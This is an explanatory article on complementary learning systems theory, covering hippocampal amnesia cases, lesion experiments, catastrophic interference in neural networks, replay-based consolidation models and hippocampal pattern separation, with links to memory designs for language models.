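# Complementary learning systems theory and episodic memory modules for language models

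## Two kinds of memory and the evidence from amnesia

Complementary learning systems theory, or CLS, proposes why mammals' brains have two memory systems instead of one. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, argued that the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records single events quickly. The neocortex, the folded sheet that makes up most of the brain's surface, learns slowly and gathers general knowledge from many events. On their account, each system does something the other cannot. Since 2024, researchers have also used the idea to design memories for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so that a model can take in new information without being retrained. In these designs, the trained model corresponds to the neocortex and an added store to the hippocampus.

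### Neural networks, weights and context

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function to produce its own signal. Signals run from an input layer, through layers in between, to an output. The weights store everything the network has learned, as Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) stress in their update of the theory, *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need*.

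Nobody sets the weights by hand. A training program shows the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and computes the error, *E*. It then works out the gradient, which is how much *E* would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

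A gradient update shifts a network's weights, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. Early networks that learned to read English words aloud needed repeated exposure to spellings and their sounds, and no single weight held the pronunciation of any one word. The weights as a whole came to fit the relationship between English spelling and pronunciation, which is why the networks could also pronounce words that were not in their training data.

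A language model is a large network of this kind, often with many billions of weights, that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers normally freeze the weights after training, so conversations with users do not change them. They do this because training is expensive and because they want to release the version they tested. One set of weights serves many people, so an update that suited one of them would alter the model for all. A hasty update to add one fact can also damage other knowledge that depends on the same weights.

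A frozen model still has its context, the text it can read while it answers. This includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents someone has added. If the context includes a note that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the model will answer accordingly. But its weights don't change, so it loses the information once that note drops out of the context.

### Episodic and semantic memory

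Psychologists divide memory for facts and events into episodic memory, which holds the details of particular events, and semantic memory, which is general knowledge detached from the events in which a person learned it. McClelland and colleagues use the example of someone who watched the first moon landing on television at a family reunion for a grandfather's seventieth birthday. The person's memory of the reunion is episodic, while knowing what Neil Armstrong said as he stepped down is semantic, in the broad sense of the word. Many people know what he said without remembering where they heard it.

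Brain damage can impair one kind of memory while largely sparing the other. K.C., a patient described in *Memory as Social Glue*, lost nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He can no longer relive events from any part of his life, yet he has kept most of what he knew before the accident about himself and the world. His injuries extended well beyond the hippocampus, so his case is better evidence that the two kinds of memory are separable than of which tissue supports each.

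McClelland and colleagues' 1995 account distinguishes the hippocampus from the neocortex by how fast each learns, not by whether it stores events or facts. On this account, episodic and semantic memories both depend on the hippocampus at first, and both can end up in the neocortex. This fits the evidence that amnesic patients have trouble learning arbitrary new facts as well as new events.

The hippocampus lies beneath the cortex on the inner side of each temporal lobe, the part of the brain nearest the ear. Areas throughout the neocortex send signals to two neighbouring strips, the perirhinal and parahippocampal cortices, which pass them to the entorhinal cortex, the main input to the hippocampus. Signals return along the same route in reverse. The entorhinal cortex is much smaller than the areas that supply it, so the hippocampus receives a heavily compressed version of neocortical activity.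 Researchers often call this whole complex the hippocampal system. The term is vague, which matters here because few of the lesions discussed below are confined to the hippocampus itself.

### Patient HM

On September 1, 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old motor winder, known in the literature as HM, whose epileptic seizures had left him unable to work. Scoville and Milner (1957) reported in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* that HM could not recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom after the operation. His family later moved a few blocks along the same street, and ten months after the move he still remembered the old address but had not learned the new one. He read the same magazines over and over without finding them familiar. Half an hour after a lunch with Brenda Milner, he could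 not name anything he had eaten or remember having eaten.

HM's intelligence was intact after the operation. He scored 112 on an IQ test in April 1955, compared with 104 before the operation, but only 67 on a standard memory scale. When asked the date at that session, he said it was March 1953.

Scoville and Milner also tested nine other patients who had undergone temporal lobe surgery. Memory suffered whenever the removal reached far enough back to damage the hippocampus and the adjoining gyrus on both sides. A patient who had lost only the tissue in front of the hippocampus remembered well, and so, in the long run, did a patient who had lost the hippocampus on one side. But as Squire and Wixted (2011) note in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.*, HM's case could not establish the role of the hippocampus itself, because the surgeon had also removed most of the amygdala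 and much of the surrounding cortex. A later patient, R.B., provided that evidence. Interrupted blood flow had destroyed a single field of his hippocampus on both sides, which left him with a lasting but milder amnesia. Damage to the hippocampus is therefore enough to impair memory, and damage to neighbouring tissue makes the impairment much worse.

HM could still hold a small amount of information in mind. He remembered a three-digit number for fifteen minutes by repeating it to himself, but as soon as something distracted him, he forgot both the number and the whole episode. In another test, an experimenter read out strings of digits, each one digit longer than the last, and repeated each string until the listener got it right. Healthy people eventually managed strings of twenty. HM managed six digits on his first attempt but never seven, even after 25 repetitions of the same string. A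 language model with a full context and nowhere else to store new information is in much the same position.

HM was better off than such a model in another respect, because he could still learn some skills. Over three days he steadily improved at tracing a shape while seeing it only in a mirror, although each day he did not remember having done it before. Other amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed print at a normal rate. However, *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that HM received verbal instructions every time and used them, so his performance always relied partly on knowledge, and his case cannot support a clean split between skill and knowledge.

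More telling evidence for CLS comes from tasks that have little to do with movement. When amnesic patients studied a list of items built on a common pattern, they judged as well as healthy people whether new items fitted the pattern, but they did poorly with the particular items they had studied. In healthy people, a single exposure to an arbitrary pair of words is enough to influence a later word-completion task. In severely amnesic patients one exposure has no effect, though many exposures can. Squire and Wixted describe an experiment in which people had to learn which object was correct in each of eight pairs. Healthy volunteers needed fewer than 80 trials. Profoundly amnesic patients needed more than 1,000 and ended up over 90 percent correct, but their performance collapsed when the experimenters changed the format of the task. These patients could still learn slowly, with a great deal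 of repetition and rigid results, whereas a language model with frozen weights cannot learn even in this way.

### Recent memories and old ones

HM also lost some memories from before his operation. He did not remember the death of a favourite uncle three years before it, though his early memories seemed vivid and intact. In the first formal test of this loss, he recognised the faces of people who had become famous between the 1920s and the 1940s at least as well as others his age did, but he did badly with faces from the 1950s and 1960s.

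Neurologists call this pattern temporally graded retrograde amnesia: patients lose recent memories but keep old ones. Squire and Wixted report that patients whose injury seemed limited to the hippocampus lost memories from the few years before it, while patients with large lesions lost several decades of memories but kept those of early life. If old memories survive without the hippocampus, they cannot be stored only there. Some researchers hold that factual knowledge can become independent of the hippocampus but personal memories never do, and tests of HM in old age found his childhood recollections bare and fact-like. Squire and Wixted reply that scans of his brain by then showed new damage elsewhere, and that other patients with similar lesions recalled their early lives in normal detail.

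Human cases are harder to interpret because researchers can't control when or where the injury occurs. They can control both in animal experiments, and McClelland and colleagues relied on three such studies. In each study, all the animals learned something, and the experimenters then damaged the hippocampal system after a short interval in some animals and a long interval in others.

Winocur (1990) let rats meet another rat that had just eaten a particular food, and later offered them that food and an alternative. Normal rats prefer the food their companion ate. Rats whose hippocampus was lesioned within a day of the meeting chose at chance, while rats lesioned later did much better. Zola-Morgan and Squire (1990) trained monkeys to pick the rewarded object in each of 20 pairs, with 14 trials per pair. After hippocampal surgery, the monkeys were badly impaired on pairs learned two or four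 weeks before the operation but not on older ones. Kim and Fanselow (1992), in *Modality-specific retrograde amnesia of fear*, gave rats foot shocks paired with a tone and lesioned the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Rats that had surgery after one day showed no fear of the place where they had received the shocks, but rats that had surgery later still feared it. Both groups still feared the tone, which fits the idea that the hippocampus matters for tying together the many elements of a scene and much less for linking a single sound to a shock.

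A gradient of this sort could arise without consolidation. The brain might store every memory twice from the start, in a hippocampal trace that fades fast and a neocortical trace that fades slowly, with nothing passing between them. Suppose, hypothetically, that the hippocampal trace contributes 60 points on a test one day after learning and the neocortical trace 30, and that four weeks later they contribute 10 and 25. Surgery after a day would lower the animal's score by 60 points, and surgery after four weeks would lower it by only 10. The gap between operated and healthy animals would shrink, as a gradient requires.

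But under this account, the operated animals have only the neocortical trace, which can only fade, so they should score 30 with early surgery and 25 with late surgery. In all three studies the animals with late surgery scored higher. Two traces that only decay cannot produce a rising curve, so something must have strengthened the memory outside the hippocampus during the weeks when the hippocampus was still intact. This strengthening is called consolidation, and the 1995 theory relies on it more than on any other finding. People often loosely describe it as a transfer, but in Squire and Wixted's account the memory does not literally move. The neocortex changes gradually until it can bring back the memory without help from the hippocampus.

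The evidence for the rising curve is weaker than it looked in 1995. In *Life, the Hippocampus, and Everything*, Sutherland (2026) recounts decades of failed attempts in his own laboratory to obtain it in rats. Old and recent memories were impaired alike. *Suppression of Neurotoxic Lesion-Induced Seizure Activity* also reports that rats lost recent and remote fear memories equally. Sutherland suspects that the lesions in the Winocur and the Kim and Fanselow experiments spared more than half of the hippocampus, and that surgery a day after learning disturbed the spared tissue while it was still stabilising the memory locally. That would produce a curve that looks like consolidation in the neocortex but has a different cause. He also thinks that a number of laboratories have similar flat results that they never published. His experiments were not exact replications, since Kim and Fanselow used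 15 shocks and his animal care committee allowed at most 12.

One result from Sutherland's laboratory fits CLS better than its other results do. When rats went through the same learning episode repeatedly over several days, the memory survived later damage to the hippocampus, whether it was recent or old. When the same number of episodes came in quick succession, the memory did not survive. A slow learner in the neocortex should behave this way. The result casts doubt on a narrower claim, that a memory of a single episode becomes independent of the hippocampus simply because time has passed. The evidence for two learners of different speeds comes from HM and the patients after him, and it would hold even if that claim were false.

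McClelland and colleagues accepted that consolidation happens and asked what it was for. If the neocortex eventually holds the memory, why doesn't the brain store new learning there directly, and why does consolidation take so long, 15 years or more in some patients? They looked for answers in how artificial neural networks learn.

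## Why one network cannot do both jobs: the 1995 argument

In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen tried a standard memory experiment, known as AB-AC, on a neural network. In the human version, volunteers learn a list of word pairs such as locomotive-dishtowel and table-street, then a second list that gives the same first words new partners, such as locomotive-banana and table-basket. As they learn the second list, the experimenter periodically tests them on the first to measure how much they have forgotten. People forget the first list gradually. McClelland and colleagues cite results from 1959 in which volunteers could still recall more than half of the first list after learning the second as well as they ever would.

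McCloskey and Cohen's network received the first word of a pair on one group of input units and a code for the list on another, and had to produce the second word. They trained it on the first list and then switched to the second. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second right. They called this catastrophic interference, the loss of old knowledge when a network trains quickly on something new. Ratcliff independently reported the same problem in 1990.

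The network was big enough for both lists, because it learned them without trouble when McCloskey and Cohen trained it on both together. Training on one list after the other caused the damage. During training on the second list, the error used to adjust the weights comes only from that list, so it doesn't reflect worsening performance on the first. Because both lists share the same weights, each correction for a new pair also changes the responses to old ones.

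McCloskey and Cohen found the same thing with addition. They trained a network until it had mastered the 17 sums that include a 1, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, and then trained it on the sums with 2. According to French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), its score on the old sums fell from 100 percent to 20 percent within five rounds and to 1 percent after ten. After 15 rounds, it got none of them right.

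A network that fails every test on old material can often relearn it much faster than it learned it the first time, so some trace of it must have survived. Later work found exceptions, and researchers now usually measure relearning time as well as recall.

Animals sometimes forget this way too. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 seconds again. Relearning 40 seconds took them as long as learning 8 had, as if they remembered nothing of the first lesson. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. Rats have a hippocampus, so a hippocampus evidently doesn't protect every kind of learning.

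### Rumelhart's network of living things

Several researchers responded to these results by trying to fix the network. McClelland and colleagues instead compared the failed network with one that had succeeded, which David Rumelhart had built in 1990 to complete simple statements about plants and animals. Its input was a concept, such as robin, and one of four relations (*isa*, *has*, *can* or *is*). Given "robin can", the network had to switch on the output units for grow, move and fly. The 15 concepts ranged from living thing, plant and animal to oak, pine, rose, daisy, robin, canary, salmon and sunfish.

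Each concept had its own input unit, so nothing in the input made a robin more like a canary than like an oak. Signals from the concept units passed through a layer of only eight representation units before combining with the relation and going on to the outputs. Training alone determined the pattern of activity across those eight units, which was the network's internal code for the concept.

McClelland and colleagues reran Rumelhart's simulation, starting from small random weights and going through the whole set of true statements 500 times. They adjusted the weights after every statement, with a learning rate of 0.1. After 25 sweeps the internal codes were still disordered, and oak's code was closer to canary's than to pine's. By 200 sweeps plants and animals had separated, but pine's code was still closest to daisy's. After 500 sweeps the two trees had similar codes, and so did the two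 flowers, the two birds and the two fish. The trees and flowers formed one larger group, and the birds and fish formed another.

The statements included facts such as "a robin is a bird", but they didn't specify what code the network should give a robin. Similar codes emerged because similar concepts call for similar responses. A robin and a canary both have wings and feathers and can fly, so a weight change that helps with one usually helps with the other. These changes add up over many sweeps, while changes that suit only one statement tend to cancel out. A great many statements reflect the differences between plants and animals, which is presumably why those differences show up first. Children seem to follow a similar course. The psychologist Frank Keil asked children whether sentences such as "This chair is an hour long" were silly or OK, and found that kindergarteners drew only two or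 three broad distinctions between kinds of things, while older children drew finer ones.

These codes help the network generalise to new things. McClelland and colleagues describe teaching it only what a sparrow is, mixed in with the rest of the training. The network gave sparrow a code like those of robin and canary, and it then correctly answered questions about what a sparrow has and can do, although it had never trained on them. Where robin and canary differ, its outputs were a compromise between the two. The network could generalise in this way because the sparrow's code overlapped with the codes of the other birds.

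These results came from interleaved learning, in which a network learns each item through many small adjustments mixed with exposure to other items.

### The penguin experiment

A sparrow is like the other birds, so McClelland and colleagues then tried an atypical one, the penguin, which can swim but can't fly. They started with the weights from the 500 sweeps and taught the network about penguins in two ways. In focused learning, they presented the penguin facts repeatedly, with nothing in between. In interleaved learning, they added the penguin facts to the full set of statements and continued training on the whole set. The learning rate was the same in both cases. They measured the error on the penguin and the average error on the 15 *can* statements that the network already knew.

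Focused learning taught the network about the penguin much faster, but it badly damaged what the network had already learned. As the network learned that a penguin can grow, move and swim, it began to give the same response for all the animals and, to a lesser extent, for the plants. Its responses for the fish improved slightly, because a penguin can do exactly what a fish can do. Its responses for the birds got much worse on the outputs that distinguish them from penguins. The damage was not quite as severe as in McCloskey and Cohen's network.

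The damage occurs because different inputs share units. The input "penguin can" switches on the units for penguin and *can*, and the *can* unit is also on for "robin can" and "oak can". Strengthening the connections from *can* towards swim and weakening those towards fly reduces the error on the penguin just as well as a change specific to penguins would. Gradient updates therefore make both kinds of change, but only the changes to the *can* connections damage what the network has learned about the robin.

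With interleaved learning, the network sees "robin can" again soon after "penguin can", and the error on "robin can" pushes the shared weights back. Over many rounds, the changes to shared weights largely cancel out, while the changes that distinguish penguins from other birds accumulate. Learning this way took much longer, partly because the penguin appeared only once in each sweep and partly because each appearance taught the network less. But the network eventually learned that penguins swim and don't fly, with barely any interference. The learning rate was the same in both conditions, so small steps could not have protected the old knowledge without interleaving.

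Something similar happens in modern language models, though they are vastly larger than Rumelhart's network. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models from three families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama) on one strange text at a time, using 1,320 such texts. According to one text, people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After a model was trained on this text, it completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water by writing that it is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. It also mentioned vermilion for sand and human skin. The effect was much weaker on questions about other subjects, such as jobs or countries.

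Training on a text caused very little spillover if the model had already given the key word a probability of more than about one in a thousand at that point in the text. Below that threshold, spillover grew as the word became less likely. This matches the contrast between the sparrow and the penguin. The training was not purely focused, because ordinary text filled seven of the eight places in each batch, but the same strange text stayed in the eighth place for 20 to 40 batches in a row.

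Sun and colleagues also found two ways to reduce the spillover by 50 to 95 percent while the model still learned the text. One was to rewrite the text so that it led up to the surprising word in smaller steps, and the other was to discard the largest weight changes. So the problem can be eased in large models, but researchers are still working out what happens inside a network when it forgets. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) tries to explain forgetting in terms of features, which are directions in a network's activity that correspond to meaningful concepts.

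### What the penguin implied about the brain

McClelland and colleagues drew three principles from these simulations. First, a network finds weights that capture the structure of a domain, and place particular facts within that structure, through gradual interleaved learning. Second, rapidly teaching new information to a network that already knows part of a domain leads to catastrophic interference. Third, a network can learn new material without interference if it learns the material gradually, mixed with examples of what it already knows.

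These principles answered the two questions that amnesia had raised. The brain stores new memories in the hippocampus first because storing them straight in the neocortex would damage the knowledge already there. Consolidation takes so long because the neocortex has to learn the new material interleaved with the old, and rushing this would cause interference again.

Interleaving requires presenting the new item repeatedly. In the simulation, the experimenters could present the penguin facts in every sweep, but most events in life happen only once. For the neocortex to learn gradually from such an event, something has to record it in a single exposure and bring it back later. McClelland and colleagues describe the hippocampus in this role as a teacher that supplies the neocortex with training examples but leaves it to work out its own codes.

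They also had one piece of evidence that focused learning harms real brains. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich had told them that highly repetitive hand movements and similar tasks caused neurons in the relevant part of the sensory cortex to lose their distinct responses, and that coordination of the limb broke down. Practicing varied exercises reversed the condition in monkeys and in people. They cite this as a personal communication, so it carries less weight than a published experiment, but it matches the pattern seen in simulation.

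### Why the slow learner has to be slow

The penguin experiment shows that mixing matters. The argument for small steps is statistical. McClelland and colleagues make it in words, drawing on an analysis by the economist Halbert White, but the simplest case can be shown in a few lines of algebra.

Suppose that a single weight, $w$, should settle at the average value of some quantity $x$ that varies from one experience to the next. It might be how strongly two units tend to be active together. After each experience the weight moves part of the way towards the latest value:

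$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(x - w_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The rule amounts to a running average in which each new experience multiplies the influence of every earlier one by $1-\eta$.

To find how accurate this average is, suppose that the experiences are independent of one another and that $x$ has variance $\sigma^2$. In the long run the weight keeps fluctuating around the true average with some steady variance $V$. Each update multiplies the old weight by $1-\eta$ and the new sample by $\eta$, so the variance after an update is $(1-\eta)^2V + \eta^2\sigma^2$. Once the variance is steady, this must equal $V$, which gives

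$$V = \frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\,\sigma^2$$

With $\eta = 1$, the weight copies the latest experience, and all the variance remains. With $\eta = 0.1$, about 5 percent remains, so the weight is as accurate as a plain average of 19 experiences. With $\eta = 0.01$, half a percent remains.

A weight with a small learning rate adapts slowly. If the true average changes, a weight with $\eta = 0.1$ needs 22 experiences to move nine tenths of the way to the new value, and a weight with $\eta = 0.01$ needs 230. Even with $\eta = 0.1$, a single event moves the weight only a tenth of the way towards the value that would record it. A learner needs a rate close to 1 to capture an event in one exposure, but a rate close to 0 to estimate what many events have in common. No single rate can do both, which is the main argument for two learners.

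Real structure can be much harder to detect than an average. McClelland and colleagues mention a model of the developing visual system in which the correlations were so weak that it took about 8,000 input patterns to determine whether a weight should increase or decrease. With a high learning rate, noise from recent patterns would have obscured these correlations.

A learning rate can also fall over time. If it is 1 for the first experience, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, the weight always equals the average of all experiences so far. McClelland and colleagues suspect that the neocortex does something similar and learns faster early in life. They suggest that a small child's neocortical codes change so quickly that the hippocampal records made with them become hard to find and interpret later, which might help explain why people remember almost nothing from infancy. But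 with a falling rate, the adult neocortex still learns slowly, and adults also have to remember things that happened only once.

The second reason for small steps is that the gradient for each weight is calculated as if the other weights were fixed, but training changes them all at once. Suppose a toy network outputs the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and the output should be 2. Raising either weight to 2 would solve the problem. But a large step along the gradient raises both to 2, and the output becomes 4, further from the target than before. A step a tenth of the size raises both to 1.1, and the output becomes 1.21, which is closer. Training can then recompute the gradient from there. Networks with several layers have many weights that multiply one another's effects, so this problem would remain even if every sweep covered every example and there were no noise.

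### Simulating amnesia by replay

If the hippocampus teaches the neocortex by replaying memories, stopping the replay early should leave a weaker memory than stopping it late. McClelland and colleagues tested whether this could produce the rising curve in the lesion experiments, in which animals did better the later they had surgery. They treated the hippocampus as a black box that presented the new memory to a small network standing in for the neocortex, and they simulated a lesion by stopping the presentations.

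McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly simulated Kim and Fanselow's rats, which had learned to fear the place where they received shocks, using a network with 16 input units, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs. The network trained once per simulated day on each of 20 random associations that stood for the rat's other experiences. After the day of the shocks, an association representing that experience was added to the daily training. The network's error on it fell smoothly, and the curve stayed within the error bars of the rats' data. But the researchers chose the learning rate to fit the data and assumed that the memory would be replayed exactly once a day. They acknowledge this, and note that nobody knew how often such replay happens. There was recent evidence that it does happen in some form, because recordings from rats showed that hippocampal cells which fired together while an animal explored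 tended to fire together again while it slept.

McClelland and colleagues' simulation of Zola-Morgan and Squire's monkey experiment was more elaborate. The monkeys had learned which object was correct in each of 100 pairs, in five batches at different times before surgery. The network had to learn the same choices while training on about 50 background items a day. Each time a monkey had seen a pair, the simulation created a hippocampal trace of strength 1, which then decayed by 2.5 percent a day. On each day before surgery, the probability that a trace would be replayed was a tenth of its strength. Each pair had 15 traces, so a newly learned pair was replayed about 1.5 times a day. After ten weeks the traces had about a sixth of their strength left, so the pair was replayed about once every four days. McClelland and colleagues give a lower figure, 0.15 replays a day, which doesn't fit their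 decay rate. The network's learning rate was 0.03.

For monkeys with an intact hippocampus, the simulation first tried to retrieve a trace and used the network's choice only if that failed. The paper reports the best-fitting of several parameter sets, each run with 200 simulated animals per condition.

The real control monkeys scored about 80 percent on pairs learned one or three weeks before surgery and about 70 percent on the oldest pairs. The monkeys with lesions scored in the low 60s on the newest pairs and about 70 percent on pairs from 11 weeks before surgery. All the simulated scores were within or close to one standard error of the real ones. The simulated rise was small, and the 1995 paper gives two reasons why the real one might be small too. The network learned a good deal during the initial training, and the hippocampal traces faded so fast that most consolidation happened in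 the first few weeks.

To compare experiments, they also reduced the account to two quantities, the strengths of the hippocampal trace ($S_h$) and the neocortical trace ($S_c$).

$$S_h(t) = S_h(0)\,e^{-D_h t}$$

$$\frac{dS_c}{dt} = C\,S_h(t)\,\bigl[1 - S_c(t)\bigr] - D_c\,S_c(t)$$

The hippocampal trace fades at rate $D_h$. The neocortical trace fades at rate $D_c$, but it also grows through replay, at a rate that depends on $C$, on how much of the hippocampal trace remains and on how far the neocortical trace is from its maximum strength. Without $C$, the neocortical trace could only fall, and the model would describe two traces decaying side by side.

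They fitted this model to the three animal experiments and to a study by Squire and Cohen of patients with depression who had received electroconvulsive therapy, which causes a temporary amnesia similar to that from hippocampal damage. Squire and Cohen asked the patients about television shows that had run for a single season.

| Experiment | Hippocampal decay per day ($D_h$) | Time for half of the trace to fade | Consolidation rate ($C$) | Neocortical decay per day ($D_c$) |
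|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winocur, rats | 0.25 | about 3 days | 0.4 | 0.075 |
| Kim and Fanselow, rats | 0.05 | about 2 weeks | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Zola-Morgan and Squire, monkeys | 0.035 | about 3 weeks | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Squire and Cohen, people | 0.001 | about 2 years | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The model has five free parameters for each experiment, three rates and two starting strengths. Each rat experiment provided only eight averages to fit, from four delays with and without a lesion. With so few data points, a good fit shows that replay could have produced the curves but is weak evidence that it did. If Sutherland is right that incomplete lesions caused the rising curve in the rats, the model fits an artefact in those two cases. The argument from interference would still hold, because it depends on how networks learn.

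Measurements of long-term potentiation offer some independent support. In this effect, electrically stimulating the inputs to hippocampal cells strengthens the connections for days or weeks. A review had found two typical rates of decay, about 0.28 a day after weaker stimulation and about 0.05 a day after stronger stimulation. The faster rate is close to the fitted value for Winocur's rats, which had only met another rat that had eaten something, and the slower rate is close to the value for Kim and Fanselow's rats, which had received 15 shocks.

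The model also implies that many details never reach the neocortex, which learns slowly from a hippocampal trace that is itself fading. What an event shares with many others needs little new learning, because the neocortical weights already fit most of it. Its peculiarities take many replays, and the trace often fades before they are learned. McClelland and colleagues use this to explain why old memories tend to keep the gist and lose the specifics. An odd detail can survive if it recurs often enough.

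Interleaving requires continued exposure to old knowledge as well as replay of new memories. These simulations simply presented the old material at the same rate with or without a hippocampus. McClelland and colleagues suggest that this exposure could come from the outside world, from thinking and reminiscing, or from spontaneous activity during sleep, but they had no data on how much each contributes. In the same year, Anthony Robins found a way for a network to supply old material itself. French explains that Robins fed random inputs to a trained network and recorded its outputs. These input-output pairs, which Robins called pseudopatterns, roughly capture what the network has learned. Mixing them with new items greatly reduced forgetting, though mixing in the original examples worked better.

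### Would less overlap solve the problem?

The interference happens because old and new items use the same units and therefore the same weights. An obvious objection is that a network that gave each item its own units should be able to learn quickly without forgetting. French (1991) had already tried this in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. He measured the overlap of two patterns on the hidden units, the ones between input and output, by taking the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaging these over all the units. The patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have no overlap, and (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3.

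His method, activation sharpening, pushes a network towards codes with little overlap. At each training step it raises the activation $A$ of the most active hidden units a little and lowers that of the others,

$$A_{\text{new}} = A + \alpha(1 - A) \quad \text{or} \quad A_{\text{new}} = A - \alpha A$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$, and then it changes the incoming weights to preserve the difference. French trained a network with eight hidden units on 11 associations, taught it one more, and counted the training cycles that it took to recover one of the originals. An ordinary network took 330 cycles on average. With one sharpened unit the figure was 81, and with two it was 58. With three it rose to 175, and with four it was 326, hardly better than no sharpening, because the codes had begun to overlap again.

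French did not think that this solved the problem. Adding an entry to a lookup table never erases another, but the table can't generalise to items it doesn't contain. He concluded that "you can't have it both ways": heavy overlap between codes allows generalisation but causes forgetting, and removing the overlap removes both. The best compromise was a moderate amount of overlap. McClelland and colleagues took up this point. In Rumelhart's network, learning about other birds carried over to the sparrow only because its code overlapped with theirs.

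The 1991 experiment did not measure the loss of generalisation, which French argued was likely but left for further study. Other researchers then found that the loss depends on the method. At a workshop that French summarised in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, Stephan Lewandowsky presented simulations in which activation sharpening reduced interference with no loss of generalisation. Methods that made hidden units respond to separate regions of the input did impair generalisation. French reported that sharpening stopped working on large sets of items, because a few active units can form only a limited number of distinct codes. So the trade-off is real, but less strict than the contrast with a lookup table suggests.

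Phil Hetherington presented a different objection at the same workshop. He first trained a network on a large body of items similar to those it would later have to learn one after another. Interference then practically disappeared, because the network's existing knowledge made its codes for the new items overlap less. This result matters a great deal for language models, which begin with more background than any other network. But background did not prevent interference in Rumelhart's network, which had 500 sweeps of training before the penguin was introduced, or in the models that learned about vermilion, which had been trained on a large share of the internet. Background helps much less with new items that break the patterns a network has learned than with items that follow them.

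Nobody has shown that two separate systems are the only way around this trade-off. French, who developed his own two-network model along the lines of the 1995 paper, thought this was far from obvious. McClelland and colleagues made the narrower argument that, given the trade-off, the brain avoids having to choose because the neocortex can use overlapping codes and learn slowly while the hippocampus uses codes that barely overlap and learns fast. The hippocampus also has to keep its codes apart to protect its own memories. It holds many of them in the same connections, for years in people, and if their codes overlapped much, each new memory would damage those not yet consolidated.

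## How the hippocampal store works, and how the theory was revised

The 1995 simulations treated the hippocampus as a store that kept new memories and replayed them, without modeling how it did so. McClelland and colleagues did have an account of how it worked, much of which went back to the neuroscientist David Marr. In 1971 Marr proposed that the hippocampus records experiences as they happen, while neurons in the neocortex learn the statistics of whole categories. Kumaran and colleagues explain the later version of the theory with an animal that encounters a lion at a watering hole and needs to remember the encounter on its next visit.

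### From an event to a code

The encounter reaches the hippocampus as a pattern of activity in the entorhinal cortex, which summarises activity in the rest of the neocortex. In rodents, about 200,000 entorhinal neurons send signals to about a million cells in the dentate gyrus, a region inside the hippocampus. About 7 to 10 percent of the entorhinal neurons are active at any one time, but only 0.5 to 1 percent of the dentate cells are. A code with so few active cells is called sparse. Strong inhibition in the dentate gyrus keeps the code sparse by letting a cell fire only when several of its inputs are active together.

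Kumaran and colleagues show what this does to similar events with five input units and ten output units. There are ten ways to pick two units out of five, so each output unit can stand for one pair and switch on only when both members are active. Suppose that the lion encounter activates inputs 1, 2 and 3, and a quiet visit to the same watering hole activates inputs 1, 2 and 4. The two events share two of their three active inputs, an overlap of 67 percent. The encounter switches on the output units for the pairs 1-2, 1-3 and 2-3, and the visit switches on 1-2, 1-4 and 2-4. They now share one unit in three, or 33 percent. (The 2016 paper gives the first overlap as 60 percent, which is actually the share of input units that are active.)

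The effect is stronger when a cell needs more inputs. If two events share a fraction $s$ of their active inputs, and each output cell needs $k$ particular inputs, then a cell that fires for one event will also fire for the other with a probability of about

$$s^k$$

If two events share 80 percent of their inputs, 64 percent of the cells active for one event are also active for the other when each cell needs two inputs to fire. The overlap falls to 33 percent when cells need five inputs and 11 percent when they need ten. Researchers call this reduction in overlap pattern separation.

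The active dentate cells then determine which cells will represent the event in the next region, CA3. Each dentate cell contacts about 15 randomly chosen CA3 cells through unusually strong connections. About 2.5 percent of CA3 cells become active, and which ones is largely random, so even similar events are represented by different sets.

Experiments in animals and people support this division of labour. Damage to the dentate gyrus makes it hard for animals to learn to respond differently in two very similar environments, but has little effect when the environments differ more. In recordings from people, neurons in the dentate gyrus and CA3 tended to respond differently to different pictures of the same famous person, and these responses were associated with success at telling pictures the volunteers had seen from similar ones they hadn't. Neurons in the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortices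 responded more similarly to different pictures of the same person.

### Getting the event back

CA3 cells also connect to one another. During the encounter, the connections among the active cells strengthen, which binds the parts of the event together. When the animal later sees the watering hole, some of those cells become active and, through the strengthened connections, activate the rest, including the ones that represent the lion. This process is called pattern completion. The entorhinal cortex also connects directly to CA3, and those connections strengthen during the event too, so recall does not need the dentate gyrus.

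When an input resembles an old one, pattern completion would bring back the old memory, while pattern separation would start a new one. In the model that Kumaran and colleagues describe, the outcome depends on how much the input overlaps with the stored pattern. With moderate or high overlap, CA3 settles on something closer to the stored pattern, and with low overlap the dentate gyrus recruits a new set of cells. An incomplete cue needs less overlap to trigger recall than a distorted one, so the sight of the empty watering hole is usually enough to bring back the memory.

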